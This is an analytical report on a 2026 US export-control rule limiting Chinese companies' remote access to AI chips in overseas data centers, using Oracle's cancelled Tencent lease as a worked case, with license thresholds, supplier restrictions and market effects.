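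The first requirement applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips knowing that they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. "Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual TPP ratings.

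The location of the data center makes no difference to this test. The law firms Morrison Foerster and Wiley both describe a test based on where the customer is headquartered, and only that reading fits BIS's stated aim of stopping Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as covering data centers in countries under US arms embargoes.

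BIS restricts the supply of chips to the data center and any later change in what they are used for. It did not redefine remote use as an export, so a Tencent engineer who logs in from Shenzhen is still not exporting anything. Wiley argues in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this "materially narrows" the position BIS had held since 2009 without entirely overturning it.

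Without the rule's provision on changes in use, a cloud company could buy chips for an American customer, install them in Malaysia and give them to a Chinese customer a month later. Under the rule, that switch needs a license if it takes the Chinese customers' share above the limit, even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export.

The requirement covers the AI chips in both of BIS's control groups, the servers that contain them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also removes BIS's common exception for foreign-made products in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value, usually up to 25%. That exception would seldom have applied to an AI server, because the chips account for most of the price.

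Providers also have to find out who their customers are. The rule's text, as quoted by Johnson, calls for "robust due diligence", including a check for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the countries concerned. Oracle would have had no difficulty with this because, as far as is known, it dealt directly with Tencent. A provider like Datasection, whose contracts reportedly reached Tencent through a third party, would have to identify the customer behind the intermediary. The words "to or for" seem meant to cover such cases.

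### Working out the limit

To find how many chips exceed the limit, divide 12 million by the TPP of one chip. For an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

A customer can therefore use up to 759 H100s before the requirement applies. The table shows the same calculation for other chips that Oracle might have supplied, using TPP figures derived from the manufacturers' specifications.

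| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Servers of eight chips | 100,000 chips as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 | 42 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 | 132 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 575 | 72 | 174 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 | 300 |

The lease would have exceeded the limit despite the uncertainties about its details. Even if the FT's sources had counted each B200 as two chips, Tencent would have been renting 50,000 of them, or 150 times the limit. To stay under the limit with H100s, Tencent could have kept less than 1% of the order. Those chips would have cost about $10.6 million a year at the implied price of $1.60 per chip-hour, instead of $1.4 billion.

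Spreading the chips over several sites would not have helped either. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Oracle might have argued that its sites in Southeast Asia were not linked, but each site would still have had to stay under the limit. Oracle would have needed 132 separate sites for 100,000 H100s, or 301 for the same number of B200s.

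The limit is low compared with a modern AI cluster, but 759 H100s could still complete DeepSeek's 2024 training run for its V3 model in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, would take more than ten years at 40% of the chips' rated speed. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power in one place to train a model like the best Chinese ones of two years ago, but far less than Tencent wanted for Hunyuan.

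The same 759 chips, running a small model such as Hy4 flash, could process about 1.1 trillion tokens a day, or about 1% of WorkBuddy's daily use. This estimate uses the same rough method that gave 70,000 chips for WorkBuddy. That capacity would be plenty for a start-up serving customers abroad, but of little help to a company with as many users as Tencent.

### What counts toward the limit

The main points on which Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment include the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power. The law firms' summaries differ on the second. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power supplied to "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley writes of power supplied to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 80 H100s in the same building, their combined TPP would be 12.6 million, which is over the limit, but each customer alone would be at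 about a tenth of the limit.

The plural reading seems more likely, because the test concerns the data center, not the individual contract. A cautious provider should probably count its Chinese customers together.

Chips are also hard to count because many cloud customers share a common pool and do not know which chips they are using. If Chinese customers can reach any chip in a pool of 5,000 but seldom use more than 500 at once, a provider could count either number. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would remove the ambiguity but leave more chips idle.

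TPP also measures speed, not the amount of computing done, so on its face the limit treats a cluster rented for a weekend the same as one rented for five years. This makes no difference to a contract like Tencent's, but the limit could apply to a small company that briefly needs 1,000 chips.

Measuring capacity is easier for providers, however. The AI Diffusion Rule's limit of 10²⁶ operations applied to the training of a single model, so a provider had to know something about the customer's work. Under the new rule, the provider only has to count chips, which it already does for billing.

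### The requirement that depends on the country

The second requirement covers advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule describes them as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The main concern is that someone will move the chips to China, so a data center in Malaysia can need a license even if none of its customers is Chinese.

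Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries do not need this license. In return, BIS gets regular reports on the shipments. Stan writes that the exempt companies must file these reports every month. Morrison Foerster says the filer is whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, which would often be Nvidia or a server maker. The two descriptions agree when an American cloud company ships its own equipment.

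The exclusion helps American cloud companies compete in Southeast Asia. A British or Malaysian rival has to apply for a license and wait, while Oracle can order the same chips for the same industrial park and only has to make sure a report is filed. The next table shows the likely result for several arrangements above the limit, assuming the customer uses the chips for general AI work.

| Provider and site | Customer | License because of the customer | License because of the country |
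|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle in Malaysia | Tencent | Yes | No, but reports |
| Oracle in Malaysia | An American AI company | No | No, but reports |
| A Japanese neocloud in Japan | Tencent | Yes | No |
| A British cloud company in Malaysia | A European company | No | Yes |
| A British cloud company in Malaysia | ByteDance | Yes | Yes |

Because Oracle is headquartered in the United States, the Tencent lease would have been exempt from the second license requirement. The first has no similar exclusion for American providers because it depends on whom the data center serves.

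The exclusion might still not have applied if DayOne, the Singapore-based company that was to be Oracle's landlord on Batam, had formally received the chips as their owner or user. Oracle could have avoided this by taking delivery itself, as a tenant that owns its servers normally would.

The first requirement may not apply to data centers inside the United States. The rule covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the last of which is BIS's term for changes within a foreign country. A chip that stays in Texas goes through none of these. Stan writes that suppliers need a license for a data center "anywhere", but Wiley describes the new controls as covering certain foreign data center activities. On Wiley's narrower reading, Oracle could rent 100,000 chips in Texas to Tencent without this license, though the officials who objected to the lease in Southeast Asia probably would not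 have welcomed that.

### What Oracle would have had to do

The company that ships the chips, transfers them or changes their use must apply for the license, so Tencent itself would not have applied. The applicant would have depended on where the chips were on 19 November, which is not publicly known. The table below covers the main possibilities, using the deadlines from AIAIAI.FYI's summary of SemiAnalysis's work.

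| State of the chips on 19 November 2026 | What the customer-based requirement would have meant |
|---|---|
| Already working for Tencent | The data center operator, Oracle, needs a license by 17 February 2027 |
| Installed, but not yet working for Tencent | Oracle probably needs a license before it gives Tencent access |
| On their way to the data center | The shipment can finish by 21 December 2026 if it meets certain conditions |
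| Not yet shipped | The supplier needs a license before shipping |

Tencent had probably not begun using the chips, so Oracle would most likely not have qualified for the 90-day grace period. Morrison Foerster describes that period as applying to data centers that were already providing significant computing power to such customers before the rule was published. Johnson says it also covers pending chip sales, but that is hard to reconcile with the separate 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

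The second row of the table is the least certain. If Oracle had installed the chips specifically for Tencent in October, it could have argued that their intended use had not changed. BIS could have answered that an idle chip supplies no computing power, so the restricted use begins when the customer logs in. BIS's argument is closer to the purpose of the rule, and a careful company would not have relied on Oracle's.

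If the chips had still been at the factory, Nvidia or AMD would have had trouble claiming not to know about Tencent, because the FT had reported the lease on 30 September and BIS treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A supplier shipping tens of thousands of chips to Oracle's sites in Southeast Asia after that date would have had good reason to ask who they were for. The FT's report could therefore have created a legal duty for companies that never signed the lease.

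Data centers that miss the deadline and continue existing services without a license "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This sounds more like a threat to stop later shipments than an ordinary penalty for a violation. It would have been a serious threat to Oracle, which needed a steady supply of chips for its sites abroad, but less so to a small neocloud that already had all the chips it planned to buy.

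### The exemption for recommendation systems

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose which product, video or advertisement a person sees next. These systems need a lot of computing power. Stan lists this exemption separately from the one for American companies.

Tencent also uses recommendation systems, for short videos and advertisements in WeChat, and might have been able to keep some of Oracle's chips for that work. But none of its stated plans for new computing power involved them. The exemption would have been worth much more to ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, depends on a recommendation system.

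Enforcing it will be difficult because the same chips can train both recommendation systems and language models. Companies have also begun to build recommendation systems much like language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart from the outside. A provider can get a written promise and watch for unusual patterns of use, but a customer with a large exempt cluster could still use it for other work.

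Morrison Foerster also asks how the exemption interacts with the 90-day deadline. A provider whose data center was already running both kinds of work for a Chinese company on 19 November has to decide how much of that work needs a license. If the exempt work does not count toward the 12 million limit, the provider could keep a large service running and bring only the rest below the limit.

### How BIS would probably have decided

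BIS would probably have refused a license for the lease. The best guide is the January 2026 rule on chips like the H200, in which BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies receiving chips outside China. That policy applies to the company that receives the chips, which here would have been Oracle. But the November rule was meant to treat remote use more like physical shipments, and if BIS would not let Tencent own chips in Malaysia, Tencent would have had a weak case for renting 100,000 of them there.

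If the chips were H100s or H200s, Oracle would have had one good argument, that a rental should not be treated more strictly than a sale. BIS reviews sales of chips in that class to buyers in mainland China case by case, so a stricter rule for rentals, which the provider can end, seems odd. The argument would have failed for B200s, because sales of those chips to buyers in China also face a presumption of denial.

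The lease would also have exceeded the reported cap on H200 licenses, which was 75,000 chips per customer. Even if BIS had treated a rental exactly like a sale to China, Oracle would have had to reduce the order by a quarter.

BIS shares such applications with the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object. The Defense Department had already put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Administration officials had also reportedly complained to Oracle about this lease, so an approval would have required them to change their minds within weeks.

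Even a successful application might have been approved too late. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments are supposed to settle an application or send it to the president within 90 days, but that period can be paused while they wait for more information. The rule also gives existing services 90 days, so a provider that needed a week or two to prepare its application could reach the deadline without an answer.

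### Whether BIS had the authority

Before the rule appeared, many supporters of tighter controls thought BIS needed a new law to regulate remote access. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power and that the House bill would secure BIS's authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* refers more cautiously to what many "perceive to be a gap".

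The form of the rule avoids much of this problem. Congress clearly gave BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, and BIS has long set conditions on what people may do with the goods afterward. The rule therefore has a strong legal basis when a supplier ships new chips to a data center that serves Tencent. The basis is weaker when a company changes the use of chips it has owned for years, and weakest when an existing service continues, because nobody ships or transfers anything. This may be why the rule threatens future shipments in that last case.

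BIS's authority was already in dispute over a different product. In June 2026, BIS used a letter to require a license for foreign access to an Anthropic AI model. A customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the requirement, partly on the ground that BIS had exceeded its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the requirement's worldwide reach unprecedented and considered the possibility that BIS had decided it could regulate remote access under existing law. A ruling against BIS on the model would not automatically undo the chip rule, since shipping a chip is much more clearly an export than letting someone use a model.

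According to Johnson, BIS also relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice-and-comment period. Agencies often use interim final rules for emergencies. The urgency here is questionable because the government had known about rented chips since at least 2023, but waiting for comments would have given Chinese companies several months to sign contracts and start using chips.

The rule's claims about earlier data centers worry lawyers more, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Wiley says flatly that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before the rule. If BIS now held that some of those arrangements were already illegal, companies could face investigations for following its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

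Oracle's exposure from the Tencent lease looks small because it cancelled the contract, probably before Tencent had used the chips. Its work for ByteDance in Johor is a better test of the government's position. In May 2026, BIS decided that data centers that might have received chips without a necessary license could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The November rule is stricter because it sets a deadline for existing services.

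### Who wrote the rule

BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security policy staff, had directed the work on this one and written the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The statement came during a quarrel between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The week before, Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over chips for China. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice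 departments defended their record in a joint statement, noting that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024.

Shortly before the release, The Information had described the process differently. Its two sources said the Commerce Department was finalizing a "long-awaited" rule, which could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts could be right. BIS had probably been drafting a rule for months, since the restriction had been in the news before, and the other two bodies may have taken over the draft or rewritten it at the end. The announcement could also have been worded to credit the Treasury, or to place responsibility there if the rule annoyed China.

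The FT's account of how the lease ended does not name the officials who raised concerns with Oracle. They could have come from BIS, which runs export controls. If the Treasury and the National Security Council were leading policy on rented chips in November, the officials could as easily have come from either of them.

The administration released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Evidently it either did not think the rule would ruin the meeting or wanted the rule in place before the two leaders talked.

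### Is the rule too strict or too weak?

The rule gave supporters of tighter controls most of what they had wanted from the Remote Access Security Act, and sooner. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole. That is accurate for a contract like Tencent's, because the lease was lawful without a license in October and would have needed one in November.

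The limit is also stricter than the one Tan proposed for very large clusters in the Carnegie article. A cluster of 760 H100s uses about a megawatt of electricity and is not very large by the standards of 2026. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the limit if they were as fast as B200s.

Unless BIS raises the limit, each faster generation of chips will make it stricter in practice. Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and at the B200's rating, five racks would exceed the 12 million limit. A Chinese retailer could soon need a license for a few racks in Singapore to run its customer service. BIS may see this as an advantage, since better chips let smaller clusters train better models.

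Splitting a lease among providers is the most obvious way around the limit. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers and have 14,000 in all, nearly as many chips as Datasection had. It could not easily train one large model on them, because the links between sites would be too slow, but it could run finished models or test many small ones. If it joined the sites with its own software, they might count as linked data centers, though no provider would know about the others.

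Shell companies are harder to deal with. A provider can check where a customer and its parent are based, but a Singapore company with no Chinese shareholders may still be buying computing power for a Chinese client. The rule's words "to or for" cover this in principle, but in practice the provider has to discover the client, and it loses revenue if it does.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that whether cloud controls were viable would depend on their scope and on how robustly the government could enforce them. The November rule leaves much of the initial checking to the providers. According to ABC News, overseas data centers that serve companies in China and the other listed countries must identify their end users. BIS could inspect that information, and billing records would show how many chips each customer had. But BIS would need access to those records in a foreign country,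 where it usually depends on the cooperation of the company and the local government.

The administration has threatened countries that do not cooperate. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures including import restrictions, new license requirements and additions to the Entity List. Malaysia has a strong reason to avoid all three, because American companies are building much of its data center industry. The threat is less useful when a provider also hides its customers from the Malaysian government.

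The rule would be much easier to enforce against a large American provider. Oracle reports to US regulators, depends on American suppliers and would have known who Tencent was. A lease of 100,000 chips under Tencent's own name is about the easiest case to enforce, while a smaller lease through an intermediary would be much harder to find.

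## Offshore leasing after the cancellation

The FT reported on 3 November that Nvidia had begun limiting its cloud customers' Chinese business before the US government did. A day later, it reported that Oracle had cancelled the Tencent lease. Later that month, companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly set a stricter condition, and Asian data center operators that had counted on Chinese tenants began looking for American ones. These changes left Tencent with little chance of replacing the Oracle lease on the same scale.

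### Limits set by suppliers

Nvidia told its data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to the FT, which cited five people familiar with the matter. Nvidia had not set such a limit before. The limit applies only to new contracts, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) reports that it applies to all of Nvidia's customers, not only to data centers in Asia.

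Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams reportedly passed on the condition only verbally, so there is no public definition of a Chinese customer or of how a provider should measure its services. A provider could count revenue or chips, at one site or across the whole company. Oracle's Chinese business was probably well below half of its cloud sales, but a site used mainly by Tencent would have failed a site-by-site test.

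Nvidia has no legal power over whom a cloud company serves, but it can refuse to sell that company more chips, which is a serious threat during a shortage. The condition is hardest on neoclouds with one large Chinese customer. Nscale made nearly 75% of its 2025 sales to ByteDance. If existing contracts count toward the share, Nscale would have to roughly triple its other sales to keep all of ByteDance's business.

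Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when asked by AFP. In a statement, the company argued that the US could win the AI race only if American AI infrastructure succeeded around the world. That argument favors selling widely, so it does little to explain a limit on customers. Nvidia may have hoped that a voluntary limit would prevent a stricter official one, but this is a guess.

The condition probably did not force Oracle to cancel, because Oracle had already signed the lease. It could have mattered if Oracle still had to order the chips and Nvidia treated the order as a new contract.

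The stricter condition came after the remote access rule took effect on 19 November. Companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would not supply any that rented even part of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. CNBC reported this on 26 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). Nvidia and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to CNBC.

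The table compares the limits for a neocloud that installs 10,000 new B200s at one site. It assumes that Nvidia counts chips and that the neocloud has no license.

| Limit | Most B200s it could rent to Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's 51% condition | 4,900 |
| The remote access rule | 333 |
| The sellers' condition | 0 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia's condition is stricter than the rule only for a provider with fewer than 680 B200s. For larger providers, the condition now matters mainly if they get a license.

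The sellers had good reason to be stricter than the rule required. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center above the limit, but it cannot easily track how a provider's mix of customers changes after delivery. It also has other buyers for almost every chip, so it loses little by refusing a sale. Earlier in the year, US authorities had charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, which probably made other sellers more cautious.

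A Chinese start-up that wants 100 B200s may not find a provider willing to rent it new ones, even though the rule allows the lease. The sellers' condition, as CNBC described it, does not cover chips that a provider already owns.

Nvidia also reportedly suspended server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. An industry insider told Yicai on 28 November that the suspension was temporary and that Nvidia had notified partners including Dell and Supermicro (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026). A complete halt would go beyond the rule, which exempts American companies from the license requirement for those four countries. It is unclear whether the suspension affected Oracle's orders.

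### Resold chips and empty data centers

Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for sale after the rule took effect. Three people described the offers to CNBC, according to Stan's *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026). One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI equipment marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had named the rule as its reason for selling. The other two said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

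Other data centers kept their chips and looked for new tenants. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power, told Bloomberg that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region that sold to "Tencent and other companies" had excess capacity and were seeking US customers for it. Jain did not name the neoclouds in the story, which The Business Times published as *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

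An American company can use chips in Asia without much difficulty. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel the 14,000 kilometers from Singapore to California, which makes no difference to a training run and very little to an agent that works for several minutes. Customers with strict rules about where they keep their data would be harder to win.

The rental price of a B300 fell about 7% between the end of October and 24 November, according to Liquid Compute's index, which covers more than 200 data center companies. The rule only partly explains the fall, because Jain said prices had already been falling during October, before BIS released the rule and the FT reported Nvidia's condition. Providers may have expected restrictions, or demand may have weakened for other reasons. Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier.

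New chips were also still scarce. Buyers had to wait 26 to 40 weeks for new B300s, according to a China Times report that Stan cites in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026). Anyone who needs chips sooner has a reason to buy the resold ones, so the surplus may not last long. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was still studying the controls but expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. But Jain expected rents to keep falling.

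The damage may last longer for the companies that own the data center buildings. Only 16% of Southeast Asia's data centers are self-built, against 48% in the United States, according to The Business Times. The rest depend on tenants, and often on lenders who want signed contracts. Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented computing power, according to Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. Yicai Global reported that lenders, citing due diligence, delayed extending the loans of a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the US rule, according to the FT.

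Oracle is better placed than most of these providers because it has large American customers and can still bring chips into the region without the country license. If it already had the chips meant for Tencent, it could probably find other uses for them, though it would now compete with neoclouds trying to do the same.

### Why prices rose inside China

While B300 rents were falling, sellers in China were asking more for the servers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November. By 26 November the price had risen to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

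| Date | B300 rent per chip-hour (Liquid Compute) | B300 server on China's black market |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | $4.55 | |
| End of October 2026 | $7.72 | |
| 9 November 2026 | | $2.8 million |
| 24 November 2026 | $7.19 | |
| 26 November 2026 | | Up to $3.4 million |

A standard B300 server has eight chips, so $3.4 million would pay to rent that many for more than six and a half years at the 24 November rate. The US price implied by Ferreira's comparison, roughly $570,000 to $680,000, would pay for between 13 and 17 months.

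A rule that splits one group of customers in two can lower prices in one place and raise them in another. Suppose data centers outside China have 1,000 chips to rent. At the current price, Chinese companies want 300 and everyone else wants 800, so there are not enough and rents rise. If a rule shuts out the Chinese companies, providers have to lower the rent until other customers take the remaining 200 chips. The Chinese companies still need 300 chips, so they look for them at home, where only a few dozen may be for sale, and bid up the price.

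Normally, traders would buy chips where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive until the prices nearly matched. Export controls prevent this, since moving a B300 to China requires a license that BIS would almost certainly refuse. Smuggling narrows the gap somewhat, but it probably supplies far fewer chips than Chinese buyers want, given the markup of five or six times. The rule was also meant to reduce smuggling through Southeast Asia, so it may have raised the price by cutting supply as well as by adding buyers.

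But a week before BIS released the rule, the price was already $2.8 million, so the rule did not create the gap. The later increase is also uncertain, because $3.4 million is the top of a range and the two figures may describe different equipment. Downing's headline calls the product a rack, but the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large racks would cost more than $5 million even at US prices.

There is no public evidence that Tencent buys on this market, and it could not have replaced the Oracle lease there. At $3.4 million per server, 100,000 B300s would cost $42.5 billion, six times the reported value of the lease.

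### China's response

China objected to the rule on 17 November, two days before it took effect. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and said China would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries, which presumably include their trade truce.

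The US let the rule take effect, but no Chinese countermeasure had become public by early December. On 26 November Stan described only a threat of one, and Yicai Global's 1 December account of the rule's effects mentions no Chinese action against American companies.

China had reasons to wait. The threat came days before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. Another restriction on rare earth exports would hurt American manufacturers, but Chinese companies might lose their licenses for H200s as a result. Officials could instead respond by privately instructing Chinese companies, and those instructions might not become public for some time.

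### What Tencent can still do

Tencent's immediate problem is training. It had been releasing a major version of Hunyuan about every two months since rebuilding its infrastructure in February, according to 卫夕指北. On that schedule, investors had expected Hy5 around the end of the year. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, has since warned of a delay but given no new date.

Money is a smaller problem for Tencent than getting the chips it wants, which it cannot do simply by spending more. It sold $1.8 billion and 26 billion yuan of notes in October, and its stakes in listed companies were worth 505.4 billion yuan.

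BIS could in principle license an offshore lease, but it would probably refuse to license one as large as Oracle's, and no application on Tencent's behalf has become public. James Mitchell, Tencent's strategy chief, said the company was leaving some prepaid contracts but had signed the long-term contracts it wanted. This suggests Tencent is cutting back on offshore leases instead of asking its providers to get licenses for all of them. He did not say how many of the remaining contracts are for chips abroad.

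Tencent can also rent below the rule's limit, though Garcia Herrero considers the limit so low that the rule covers almost any AI data center. A few hundred chips would let Tencent test new designs on small models or serve customers in Southeast Asia, but would not be enough to train the next Hunyuan model. The sellers' condition will make even small leases harder to find.

The H200 is the most useful Nvidia chip that Tencent may still be able to buy. US licenses reportedly allow up to 75,000 per customer, and Tencent had received about 10,000 by August. The other 65,000 would provide about two thirds of the Oracle lease's computing power if Oracle's chips were H100s. Tencent could also put them all at one site in China, which would make them better for training than chips spread across several Oracle sites. The main obstacle may be the Chinese government, which has discouraged purchases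 from Nvidia and barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers.

Tencent could also buy weaker cards that US rules allow, apparently including the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation graphics card. Such cards generally have slower memory than data center chips and lack Nvidia's fastest chip-to-chip connections, so they suit running small models better than training large ones. Downing wrote on 9 November that Chinese companies were running short of both compliant cards and chips to rent abroad.

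Chinese chips are the option Tencent has talked about most. The company is still adding capacity from domestic suppliers, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). The insider who described Nvidia's suspended shipments expected Chinese companies to fill new data centers with domestic servers next year, even if this meant slower progress and lower returns. Tencent's executives have made a strong case for running models on these chips, but they have not said that the company will train the next Hunyuan model on them.

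The rule may also make it harder to produce some Chinese-designed chips. Garcia Herrero writes that manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung need a license to make chips designed in China. Tencent's own designs would then depend on Chinese factories, where Huawei and others already compete for capacity.

Tencent could take back some of the computing power it rents to others. In August its managers said they could resell prepaid computing power at a profit of 30% or more but would not. By November they were giving more capacity to paying customers. 卫夕指北 suggests this was because investors wanted a return on the spending and more efficient models had freed some chips. Tencent may also be renting out chips poorly suited to training, in which case taking them back would not help Hunyuan much.

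Tencent's products do not depend entirely on Hunyuan. WorkBuddy, its office agent, also runs models from other companies, and Lau said it had become the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. A delay to Hunyuan therefore need not hold back WorkBuddy, unless the same restrictions also delay the other developers.

More efficient models can save computing power quickly. Xiaowei, the agent inside WeChat, uses a small specialized model. Lau expected that offering it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than Tencent spent on its Yuanbao chatbot in one quarter earlier this year. Some of Xiaowei's work could eventually run on users' phones.

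Efficiency also helps with training, but more slowly. Lau said computing efficiency was doubling every year. If that continued, Tencent would have to wait about a year before half the chips it had planned to use could complete the same training run in the planned time. American developers would benefit from many of the same improvements while also adding chips, so Tencent could keep improving its models and still fall further behind.
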